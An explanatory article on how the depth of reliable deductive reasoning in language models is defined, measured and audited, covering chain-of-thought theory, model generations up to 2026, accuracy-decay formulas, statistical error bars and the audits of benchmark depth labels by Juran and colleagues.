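# How the Depth of Reliable Deduction Has Grown Across Language Model Generations

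## What is inference depth, and which generations of models are compared?

Deduction is reasoning in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, if all cats are carnivores and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore. Logicians call this step *modus ponens*, and Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built a test for language models out of chains of these steps. Large models rarely fail at a single step. Chains are harder because each conclusion becomes a premise of the next step, so one early mistake can make all the later steps wrong.

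Inference depth is the number of deductive steps that must be done in sequence to reach the answer. A model's reliable depth is the greatest inference depth at which its accuracy stays at or above a stated threshold, such as 80 percent. Both terms refer to work the model does in its own text. Problems are much easier for a model that can call a logic program. An ordinary interpreter for Prolog, a programming language built on logic, needs about half a second for the largest problems in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), by Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim.

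### A worked example

Test designers usually invent their premises, so that a model cannot simply recall the answer. A small problem of this kind has two facts, that Ines is quiet and that Ines is tall, and five rules:

1. Anyone who is quiet is patient.
2. Anyone who is patient and tall is careful.
3. Anyone who is careful is trusted.
4. Anyone who is trusted is busy.
5. Anyone who is patient is cheerful.

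The question "Is Ines busy?" has an inference depth of 4 because answering it takes four steps, each depending on the one before. Ines is quiet, so by rule 1 she is patient. She is patient and tall, so by rule 2 she is careful. Rule 3 then makes her trusted, and rule 4 makes her busy. Rule 5 is a distractor. It applies once we know Ines is patient, but its conclusion, that she is cheerful, is true without helping to answer the question. "Is Ines tall?" has depth 0 because the answer is already in the text. When a conclusion has several proofs, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, use the depth of the shallowest.

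Depth is easy to confuse with other things that make a problem hard, such as length. The example has seven premises and a depth of 4. Adding thirty facts about other people would make the text several times longer without changing the depth, while the question "Is Ines patient?" has depth 1 against the same text. In the main test set used by Al-Negheimish and colleagues, the median problem grows from 133 tokens (words or fragments of words) at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22. Depth and length correlate at 0.97, so a fall in accuracy could come from either. To separate the two, the researchers wrote a second set in which every problem has about 2,600 tokens and only the question changes, from depth 0 to depth 10.

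The total number of steps can also exceed the depth. Suppose that instead of stating that Ines is tall, the text stated that she is over two metres and that anyone over two metres is tall. The proof would then have five steps, but its depth would still be 4, because a solver can work out that she is tall and that she is patient at the same time. A model that writes down its reasoning has to write all five steps.

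Search is the number of alternatives a solver has to consider, and it can grow without changing the depth. If being patient led to twenty further traits and each of those to others, a solver working forward from the facts might try many of them before reaching "busy", but the depth would still be 4. For this reason, Saparov and He grade each written step on whether it follows and on whether it leads towards the goal. A step to "Ines is cheerful" would pass the first check and fail the second. The amount of search also depends on the direction in which the solver works. A solver that starts from the question finds that only rule 4 concludes "busy", only rule 3 concludes "trusted", and so on back to the facts, so it never considers the distractor. Al-Negheimish and colleagues give every conclusion exactly one rule that can produce it, so a backward solver has no choices to make.

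### Why written steps extend a fixed network

The models compared are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. To produce one token, a transformer passes the text up through the stack once. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so a calculation can build on another's result only if that result comes from an earlier layer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 96 layers. If its next token has to be the answer, GPT-3 can do only 96 successive rounds of computation, however hard the question is.

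One deductive step may take several layers, and some chains of steps can be shortened, so 96 layers do not mean a limit of 96 steps. For example, a solver can merge "quiet people are patient" and "patient people are kind" into "quiet people are kind". By merging other neighbouring pairs at the same time, it can reduce a chain of eight such rules to one in three rounds. However, the number of rounds is fixed, while problems can grow without limit.

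Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with logic circuits. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results place transformers that answer at once inside a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) point out in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the general problem of reasoning over if-then rules, like those about Ines, lies outside TC⁰ if standard conjectures hold.

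A chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer, gets around the limit. Once the model has written "Ines is patient", those words become part of its input, so the same 96 layers run again with the first step already done. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can, by writing T intermediate tokens, compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a chain adds little if it grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A chain that grows in proportion to the input's length is enough to track any finite-state machine, and one that grows as a polynomial of that length lets the model solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, including those with if-then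 rules.

These theorems describe what a network could compute on inputs of every size with some ideal setting of its weights. Training may not find those weights, and a real model that writes out its steps can still get one wrong. The theorems also don't rule out a large network answering a four-step question without writing out the steps. They give good reason to expect a difference between models that answer directly and models that write out their steps, but the size of that difference has to be measured by experiment.

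One early experiment suggests that models benefit from the content of what they write, not just from the extra computing time. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a model write a row of dots before answering arithmetic problems, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. It did about as well as it did without the dots. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either. Both results fit the account above, since dots contain no intermediate conclusions for the model to use, and reasoning written after the answer cannot affect it.

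### The generations, from 2020 to 2026

**Fine-tuned transformers (2020 to 2021).** Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a general text model, to answer only true or false on generated problems with 1 to 16 facts, 1 to 9 rules and depths of up to 5. In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) similarly fine-tuned the larger T5-11B, but to produce proofs. In one version, the model wrote one single-step conclusion, a loop outside the model added it to the premises, and the model ran again until nothing new followed. This resembles a chain of thought, except that the loop organised the steps. These models had trained on tens of thousands of problems made by the same generator as the test, so their high scores are not directly comparable with those of general-purpose models.

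**GPT-3 and prompting with examples (from 2020).** GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), changed how people used a model. Brown and colleagues put solved examples, typically 10 to 100, into the prompt without changing the parameters. One model could then attempt any task that fitted into its 2,048-token window. When the examples contained only questions and answers, the model still answered without writing out intermediate steps.

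**Chain-of-thought prompting (from 2022).** Wei and colleagues changed only the examples in the prompt, adding a few sentences of reasoning to each, and the model then wrote out its own reasoning. In their tests, this helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains. Other researchers soon found that the instruction "let's think step by step" alone could have a similar effect. Because the weights stay the same, chain-of-thought prompting allows an unusually clean comparison between a model answering directly and the same model writing out its reasoning first.

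**GPT-4-class models (2023 to 2024).** It is harder to say what changed in this generation, because the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, data and training method. It describes a transformer trained to predict the next token and then tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) gave the same kind of true-or-false deduction problems to leading models of December 2023 and September 2024. With a plain prompt, the earlier models mostly answered in one word, whereas GPT-4o wrote out its steps unasked. McGinness and Baumgartner suspect hidden instructions from the provider, partly because the openly available Llama 3.1 405B still gave very short replies. Training could produce the same habit, and the two look alike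 from outside. Either way, leaving chain of thought out of the prompt no longer ensured that a model would answer without it.

**Reasoning models (from late 2024).** OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1-preview on September 12, 2024, a model trained by reinforcement learning to use a long chain of thought. OpenAI gave few details of the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe a few months later, and its first stage is simple enough to describe. For each question, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sampled 16 attempts from the model and let a fixed rule check the final answer: does the number in the box match, does the code pass its tests? Nobody graded the reasoning. A second reward, of equal weight, went to attempts in the right format, with the working between special markers. Each attempt then received a score relative to its group,

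$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r is the reward. Leaving the format reward aside, if 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the text of the first kind more likely and of the second kind less. If all 16 are wrong there is nothing to choose between them, so a problem far beyond the model's reach teaches it nothing.

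Under this training, DeepSeek's model began to write longer chains, which grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and to go back and check its work, all without being shown how. It also suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often. Thinking tokens are the tokens a reasoning model writes before its final answer. In McGinness and Baumgartner's tests, the reasoning models of June 2025 used more than a thousand tokens under most prompts, on problems that needed at most three deductive steps. OpenAI chose to hide o1's raw thinking from users and show a summary, which makes it harder for outsiders to find where a chain went wrong.

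**The models of 2026.** The publicly described training method has changed little, but the way models allocate their thinking has changed. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI still reports using reinforcement learning to teach its models to think before they answer. Users choose a level of effort, and OpenAI states that within a level its models spend fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. In the strongest models, thinking can no longer be turned off. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests for no thinking, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists adaptive thinking as "always on" for that model and its successor, Fable 5.1. Researchers therefore cannot directly compare these models' performance with and without thinking, as chain-of-thought prompting allowed in 2022. Depth tests also lag behind releases. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.5 and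 Claude Opus 4.7, but none from the GPT-6 family.

### Three ways reliable depth could have grown

Reliable depth may have changed across generations in one of three ways. It may have grown smoothly, with each release reasoning reliably for a few more steps than the last, regardless of what its developers changed. In that case, models within one generation should also differ from each other, and the move to a new kind of training should not bring an unusually large gain. Alternatively, depth may have stayed nearly flat until written reasoning or reinforcement learning was introduced, then risen sharply. Or the pattern may depend on the task, so that the same two models might differ greatly on chains of rules but only slightly on a puzzle that needs search.

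More than one answer can be partly true, since depth could jump in one kind of task and grow gradually in another. Dates alone will not show which answers are right either. Size, data and tuning may all have changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and OpenAI has not disclosed by how much, so a jump in depth between the two models would not show which change caused it.

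## How can the greatest reliable depth be measured so that models can be compared?

A depth test produces a curve of accuracy against inference depth. Reliable depth reduces the curve to one number. If A(n) is a model's accuracy on problems of depth n, its reliable depth at threshold s is

$$H_s = \max\{N : A(n) \ge s \text{ for every } n \le N\}$$

The greatest reliable depth is the last depth before accuracy first drops below a threshold s. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same quantity, called horizon length, but counts the first step below the threshold instead of the last one above it. *Unlocking the Capabilities of Thought* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) defined a "reasoning boundary" as the greatest difficulty at which accuracy equals a set value.

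These definitions agree when accuracy only falls as depth increases, but real accuracy curves also rise in places, and then the definitions can disagree badly. In a benchmark described below, DeepSeek's chat model solved 37.5 percent of one kind of problem at depth 5, 30 at depth 10, 45 at depth 15 and 52.5 at depth 20, after which its accuracy fell again. At a threshold of 50 percent, the model's reasoning boundary is about 20, but its reliable depth is below 5.

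### From step accuracy to depth

Suppose a model makes each step correctly with probability p. It completes N steps with probability p multiplied by itself N times. Setting this equal to the threshold and taking logarithms gives the depth:

$$p^{H} = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Sinha and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that step accuracy is the same at every step, that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, and that the model never repairs a mistake. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) proposes the same exponential decay as a law for an ideal reasoning model. The formula rarely gives a whole number, so reliable depth is the result rounded down.

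| Step accuracy p | Depth at 50% | Depth at 80% | Depth at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 10.5 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 105 |

When p is close to 1, depth is nearly proportional to 1/(1 − p), so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can go about ten times as deep. A test of single steps would barely separate a model with 99 percent accuracy from one with 99.9 percent, but at a 50 percent threshold their depths are 69 and 693 steps. Sinha and colleagues argue from this that progress can look slow on short tasks while the length of the tasks a model can finish grows quickly.

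The measured depth depends on the success threshold about as much as on the model. The ratio of the 50 percent depth to the 90 percent depth is ln(0.5)/ln(0.9), or 6.6, whatever the value of p. Two researchers who tested the same model on the same problems could therefore correctly report depths of 69 at the 50 percent threshold and 10.5 at the 90 percent threshold. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the formula to agents that carry out software tasks, and finds that the task length at a 99 percent threshold is about a seventieth of the length at 50 percent.

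No accuracy threshold suits every purpose. The depth at which accuracy falls to 50 percent is the easiest to estimate, because locating the middle of a falling curve takes relatively few trials. But few people would call a model reliable if half its conclusions were wrong, and a high threshold better matches what users of those conclusions need.

### When the assumptions fail

In real tests, accuracy often decays more sharply than geometrically. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models repetitive tasks, such as shifting every letter of a string by one place or adding two long integers. They disabled tools and posed about 100 problems for most lengths. Geometric decay fit none of their 19 curves. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect at short lengths, then fell faster than the formula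 allows. This shape brings the 90 and 50 percent lengths closer together. Their fitted curves imply a 50 percent length between about 2 and 5.5 times the 90 percent length, compared with 6.6 times under geometric decay. These tasks are not deduction, and the steps in the letter task don't depend on one another, so the exact ratios may not apply to chains of rules.

Chen and colleagues found an even steeper fall when GPT-3.5 planned solutions to maths problems. Its accuracy was above 90 percent on problems with fewer than two steps and below 10 percent on those with more than four. If each added step reduced accuracy by the same proportion, the depth at which accuracy reached 10 percent would be about 22 times the depth at which it was 90 percent.

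Step accuracy can also depend on the length of the whole problem. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, compute a series in which each value is the previous one times a given number, plus another given number. The 24-step problems were the first halves of the 48-step problems. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem stopped there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. These results imply step accuracies of 99.4 and 98.6 percent. With a new set of problems, Zhao traced most of the loss to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A value of p measured on short problems may therefore be too high for long ones.

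Mixed difficulty has the opposite effect and makes a curve look too flat. If a model has a step accuracy of 0.99 on half of a test's problems and 0.9 on the other half, it solves about 63 percent of them at depth 10. A single p fitted to that result would predict about 10 percent at depth 50, but the true figure is just over 30 percent, because the model still solves most of the easy problems. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew his earlier suggestion that agents fail at a constant rate. Zhao proves that the success curves that led Ord to do so cannot show whether the failure rate declines within a task, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curves.

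The assumption that models never repair mistakes is wrong for reasoning models that check their own work. A p fitted to their answers measures only the errors that survive checking. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and Bei, 2025) raises a different objection, that accuracy need not fall exponentially with length because most tokens in a long text carry almost no risk and the errors that matter occur at a few decisive points. This is a good reason not to count tokens, but it has less force against counting deductive steps, because every step is decisive in a chain like the one about Ines.

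For these reasons, the depth at which measured accuracy crosses the threshold is a better basis for comparison than a depth calculated from p. Fitting a smooth curve does little harm if the crossing lies within the tested range. Hou and colleagues tried four curves that allow a sharp fall, and the estimates of the length at which accuracy reaches 50 percent typically agreed to within 6 percent. Extrapolating to untested depths or from one threshold to another is much riskier.

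### Correcting for guesses

Many deduction tests ask whether a statement is true or false, and a coin would get half of those questions right. The usual correction rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. With accuracy a and chance level c,

$$a_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

A model that scores 67 percent on a true-or-false test is only 34 percent of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy, since (0.67 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.34.

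Without this correction, the form of the answer can change a model's apparent depth. A model that has a step accuracy of 0.99 and guesses whenever its chain goes wrong has an 80 percent depth of about 22 when the answer can't be guessed. On true-or-false questions, its 80 percent depth rises to about 51, because it only has to complete 60 percent of its chains correctly and guesses correctly on half of the remaining 40 percent. With a 50 percent threshold, its depth on true-or-false questions would have no limit.

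If 70 percent of the correct answers in a test are "false", a model that always answers "false" scores 70 percent without reasoning, so 70 percent is a better value for c than 50. The correction assumes that a model guesses when its chain of deductions breaks. A model that misreads a rule the same way each time may instead score below chance, which makes its corrected score negative.

### How many problems to pose at each depth

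Suppose a model solves n problems of one depth without a mistake. If its true accuracy were R, a faultless run would have probability R to the power n. To claim an accuracy of at least R with confidence C, we need this probability to be no more than 1 − C, so

$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - C)}{\ln R}$$

This is the depth formula with trials in place of steps. Quality engineers call it the success run theorem, and Quality Digest gives the example of 59 faultless samples for 95 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence. Claiming 90 percent accuracy with the same confidence takes 29 faultless trials, or 46 trials if one contains a mistake. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* works through the case of 99 percent accuracy, which takes 299 faultless trials. With 100 faultless trials, the confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent is only about 63 percent.

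Most results include some mistakes and need an error bar. The textbook formula is accuracy plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of a(1 − a)/n, where a is the accuracy and n is the number of problems. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula is unreliable on small tests. If a model solves 40 problems out of 40, the error bar has zero width, which wrongly implies that the accuracy is known to be exactly 100 percent. They recommend the Wilson interval, which would run from 91 to 100 percent here, or a Bayesian equivalent. In the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Wilson intervals from only 15 trials contained the true accuracy about 96 percent of the time. Intervals from bootstrapping, which resamples the observed results, contained it 69 percent of the time.

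Uncertainty about a model's accuracy can become a large uncertainty about depth. If a model solves 20 of 40 problems at depth 69, the Wilson interval for its accuracy is 35 to 65 percent. If accuracy decays geometrically with depth, the model's 50 percent depth could be anywhere from about 46 to 110. Testing at several depths narrows the range.

Trials also provide less information when their outcomes are correlated. Hou and colleagues put ten problems in each prompt and found that answers within a prompt tended to be right or wrong together. In the worst case, this multiplied the variance by 5.9, so 100 problems provided about as much information as 17 independent ones.

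### The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark

Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, set out to summarise a model's depth on each task by one fitted p. They wrote generators for three tasks:

- In the grid task, a model tracks nine numbers in a 3 × 3 grid through rotations, corner swaps and row shifts.
- In the pointer task, it tracks seven variables that hold different digits, through shifts and additions.
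- In the social task, ten agents have alliances and rivalries. Each step adds one relationship, and the model must work out all the others that now follow.

The social task is the closest to deduction from rules. The model writes out the state after each step, and the number of steps ranges from 5 to 50 in increments of 5. Chapra and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, with 40 trials per model at each depth of each task, or 6,000 in total.

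They then chose the p that made the observed results most probable. For Claude it was 0.987 on pointers, 0.929 on the grid and 0.863 on social relations, which the formula converts to 50 percent depths of 53, 9.4 and 4.7. Gemini and DeepSeek did about as well as Claude on the grid but worse on the other two tasks. GPT-4o-mini and Llama did far worse on all three tasks, and together they gave one correct answer in 800 attempts on the social task.

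The accuracies that Chapra and colleagues publish do not support their claim that the geometric curve fits without exception. The table below compares the percentages predicted by the fitted p with those observed.

| Model and task | p | Depth 5: predicted / observed | Depth 10 | Depth 20 | Depth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, pointers | 0.987 | 94 / 97.5 | 88 / 90 | 77 / 67.5 | 52 / 55 |
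| DeepSeek, pointers | 0.955 | 79 / 37.5 | 63 / 30 | 40 / 52.5 | 10 / 12.5 |
| Claude, grid | 0.929 | 69 / 57.5 | 48 / 25 | 23 / 7.5 | 3 / 10 |
| Claude, social | 0.863 | 48 / 35 | 23 / 5 | 5 / 0 | 0.1 / 5 |

The curve fits Claude's results on pointers well but fits DeepSeek's poorly. A flat line at DeepSeek's average accuracy would have less than half the squared error. Yet the published confidence interval for DeepSeek's p is narrow, 0.948 to 0.960, which would put its 50 percent depth between 13 and 17. Chapra and colleagues calculated that interval by simulating results from the fitted curve, which assumes the curve's shape is correct.

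On the social task, the fitted p overstates what Claude could do at the depths where it had any real success. The headline figure of 4.7 steps is also an extrapolation, since the shallowest problems had five steps and Claude solved only 35 percent of those. The result at depth 5 alone implies a p of 0.81 and a 50 percent depth of 3.3. The fitted p is probably higher because Claude gave 9 correct answers in 240 attempts at depths of 25 or more, where even the fitted value of 0.863 implies only about 2. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, because the final question concerns a single pair of agents, and over half of Claude's correct answers on this task followed incorrect steps. The fit does not correct for chance.

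The benchmark also provides little evidence about recent progress, because Chapra and colleagues tested no reasoning-specialised models. They say they had no access to o1, o3 or DeepSeek-R1 when they submitted the paper. They suspect that the early failure on the social task reflects a limit of the transformer architecture, but accept that good results from reasoning-specialised models would count against this.

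### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Models should be compared on the same task generator, because Claude's fitted depth varies more than tenfold within this one benchmark. This is partly because the amount of work in a "step" varies. One new alliance can change many relationships, while one shift on the grid moves three numbers. The generator also determines how the prompt grows with depth, which was enough to change step accuracy in Zhao's experiment. Depths from different generators are therefore a poor basis for ranking models, even if they were measured with the same threshold and correction for chance.

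The wording of the prompt matters too. Chapra and colleagues tried five versions of the social task on Claude at depth 15, with 20 trials each. Claude solved none of the 80 problems in four of the versions and 4 of 20 in the fifth, which labelled each agent's position with a slot marker. They have no explanation for the difference.

A model that runs out of tokens cannot finish a proof it might otherwise have completed, so comparing models requires either a common token limit or limits high enough not to affect the results. Sinha and colleagues allowed reasoning models 32,000 tokens a turn and models prompted to write out their steps 10,000, after checking that both limits were high enough for the task. A comparison also requires one rule for runs that end without a readable answer. When Zhao gave gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, 96-step problems, 69 of 800 runs ended this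 way, 21 of them at the token limit, and Zhao counted all 69 as wrong. Hou and colleagues excluded unreadable replies from their totals.

Access to tools changes what a test measures. On a set of maths problems with long solutions, Chen and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 57 to 72 percent by letting it use tools for the calculations, and to 78 percent by having it write its solution as a program.

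Finally, researchers need to give each model the same number of attempts and score them in the same way. A model with a 50 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but only a 6 percent chance of succeeding in all four. Taking a majority vote changes the result less, and Sinha and colleagues found that it only slightly increased the length of task that models could complete. Zhao cites an analysis of AI agents in which requiring four successes out of four reduced the 50 percent task length by a factor of about 2.3. Under geometric decay the factor would be four, because four runs of N steps contain 4N steps that must all succeed.

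## Does a problem's stated depth match the steps a solver must take?

A curve of accuracy against depth is only as reliable as its depth labels. A problem's label usually comes from the program that generated it. The program makes up a proof of the desired depth, lists the proof's starting points as premises, adds some distractors and records the proof's depth. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, call this planting. A planted five-step proof shows that five steps are enough but not that five are needed, because the problem may also have a shorter proof, or another that shares no steps with the planted one.

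*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) presents FLD×2, a collection of generated deduction problems built as training data. Its generator extends the one described in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (2023). That earlier generator picks an inference rule at random, then joins another to its conclusion, and repeats this until the proof reaches the requested depth. FLD×2 proofs have 1 to 8 steps and draw on about 50 inference rules, compared with 13 basic rules in the earlier generator. Many of the added rules are compound rules, which combine several basic steps into one. Morishita and colleagues included them because language models struggle to build long proofs from basic rules alone. But compound rules also create shortcuts, which the generator doesn't check for.

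### A five-step chain with no mandatory step

Suppose the premises are the fact a and five rules: a→b, b→c, c→d, d→e and e→f. The question is whether f is true. A solver that can only apply rules to facts has to derive b, c, d, e and f in that order. All five steps are mandatory, meaning they occur in every possible proof.

If the solver can also merge two rules into one, so that a→b and b→c give a→c, it can derive c from a without deriving b. It could also merge all five rules into a→f and apply that to a. Juran and colleagues count 42 proofs of f, which is the number of ways to bracket six items in a row. Each proof uses all six premises and takes five steps, but no step occurs in all 42, so the number of mandatory steps falls from five to zero even though the problem is unchanged.

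Merging also reduces the inference depth. In the first round, the solver can derive b, merge b→c with c→d, and merge d→e with e→f. It derives d in the second round and f in the third.

Juran and colleagues therefore measure several properties of each problem:

- The shallowest proof is the one with the fewest levels, where steps on the same level don't depend on each other. Its height is the inference depth.
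- The smallest proof is the one with the fewest steps in total.
- The mandatory steps are those in every proof. To find them, the researchers take one proof, block each of its steps in turn and check whether the conclusion is still reachable.
- The minimal proofs are all the different proofs that contain no superfluous step.

With merging allowed, the chain has a depth of 3, a smallest proof of 5 steps, no mandatory steps and 42 minimal proofs. A problem without mandatory steps can still require many steps. If a conclusion has two 10-step proofs that share no steps, no step is mandatory, but a solver needs at least 10.

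### How much depth the datasets require

Juran and colleagues audited eight datasets in this way. The table gives averages for samples of 300 to 400 problems from three of them.

| Problems | Stated depth | Levels in shallowest proof | Steps in smallest proof | Mandatory steps | Share with no mandatory step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.05 | 4.74 | 0.7% |
| FLD×2, depth 5 | 5 | 2.38 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 18% |
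| ZebraLogic, single cells | none | 2.79 | at most 3.48 | 0.84 | 71% |

Nearly all of ProofWriter's stated depth is required. Tafjord and colleagues listed every proof of every answer and labelled each question by its shallowest proof, which explains the match in the third column. The new finding is that 94 percent of the steps in the smallest proofs are mandatory. Some depth-5 questions have more than 3,000 possible proofs, but the audit suggests that such questions are rare.

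The audited FLD×2 problems labelled depth 5 have an average of only 2.08 mandatory steps. Part of the gap arises because FLD×2 counts applying a general statement to a particular individual as a separate step and the audit does not. Without those steps, the average label for these problems is 4.35. The smallest proofs match the adjusted count up to depth 4, but about half of the depth-5 problems have a shortcut. Across all depths, 40 percent of problems have no mandatory step, in some cases because the conclusion is already among the premises. The audit left out 35 percent of depth-5 problems because they need forms of reasoning outside its rules, such as making an assumption for the sake of argument. If those problems have more mandatory steps, the average for all depth-5 problems is higher than 2.08.

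ZebraLogic, by Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), consists of grid puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in each house, what they drink and so on. The generator removes clues while the solution stays unique. Juran and colleagues confirmed that every remaining clue is needed for the full grid, but found that 71 percent of the cells they audited have no mandatory step. About a third of all the cells are given outright or take one step, and another third can be reached in several ways from the same clues. The audit covers only cells that a solver can fill without testing a guess. Its result is mainly a warning against scoring models by the share of correct cells, but Lin and colleagues mostly score whole grids.

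Other datasets also overstate how many steps a problem needs. ProverQA's makers checked its logic questions with a theorem prover, yet the stated reasoning uses more premises than necessary in 8 percent of easy problems and 54 percent of hard ones. *REALHOP* (2026) reports a similar gap in questions meant to require facts from several passages, which models can still answer correctly after the evidence for one step is removed.

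The number of mandatory steps depends on which inference rules a solver may use. Adding a rule can make a mandatory step optional but not the reverse, so the finding that most FLD×2 steps are optional would still hold if more rules were allowed. When Juran and colleagues also allowed contraposition, which turns "if A then B" into "if not B then not A", the average number of mandatory steps at depth 5 fell from 2.08 to 1.37.

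The ProofWriter result is less certain because the audit translated those problems into a form in which the solver only applies rules to facts. A solver that also merged rules could avoid some of the steps. Conversely, a model that never merges rules may need more than two particular steps on a depth-5 FLD×2 problem. Some of the difference between the two datasets therefore comes from the inference rules used to audit them.

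### Whether mandatory steps predict errors

Juran and colleagues gave 763 FLD×2 problems to two open models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at low reasoning effort. Each model had to say whether the premises proved a statement, disproved it or left it open. The premises always proved or disproved the statement, and almost all the errors were answers of "open". gpt-oss-120b got 67 percent right. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 90.5 percent of its readable answers right, or 83.5 percent if unreadable ones count as errors.

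Both models made more errors on longer proofs, but FLD×2's wording caused some of these errors. It expresses many general rules with words such as "some" or "something", and the models often read these rules as statements about one particular thing. At the same stated length, gpt-oss's accuracy was 20 to 40 percentage points lower on problems that used a general rule. Replacing only the ambiguous word, for example "something" with "everything", raised its accuracy on 161 such problems from 59 to 66 percent. DeepSeek's rose from 58 to 63 percent, though the uncertainty interval for that gain includes zero.

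To avoid these flaws, the researchers generated new, clearly worded problems in which every step is necessary. Generating proofs in the usual way and discarding the bad ones is wasteful for long proofs, because at 30 steps only 5 percent of ordinary propositional logic problems need all their planned steps. The new generator instead works backwards from the conclusion and avoids patterns known to have shortcuts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on problems where the premises prove or disprove the statement.

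| Model and effort | 1–3 mandatory steps | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 89 | 40 | 13 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 90 | 45 | 22 | 13 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, low | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

DeepSeek's model made no errors, including on the 166 problems with 13 to 20 steps, so the test did not reach its limit. Even at high effort, gpt-oss's accuracy fell below 50 percent on problems with 4 to 7 steps. At the greatest depths it scored well below the 33 percent expected from guessing, because it tended to answer "open" when it failed to find a proof. In every error the researchers traced by hand, the premise that gpt-oss reported missing was in the text.

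Deeper problems also have more premises, which might explain the fall in accuracy. Among problems with fewer than 15 premises, accuracy still dropped from 58 percent on those with up to 7 steps to 17 percent on those with 13 or more. This only partly controls for the number of premises, which can still vary within that group. In a statistical fit that included both factors, mandatory steps and premises had about the same effect on gpt-oss at high effort.

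Two problems with identical structure can also differ greatly in difficulty. In Blocksworld, a model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld only renames the objects and actions, and the audit found the same plan lengths and mandatory actions in both versions. Models released before o1 solved up to 62.6 percent of the original problems but under 5 percent of the renamed ones.

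### Moves, search spaces, conflicts and operations

Many tests measure difficulty in units other than deductive steps. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues make puzzles larger and count the moves in a solution. Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs, takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. Swapping n red and n blue checkers takes (n + 1)² − 1. Raising n from 5 to 10 increases the count from 31 to 1,023 for Tower of Hanoi and from 35 to 120 for the checkers. The number of moves needed to rearrange blocks is roughly proportional to the number of blocks, according to *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026).

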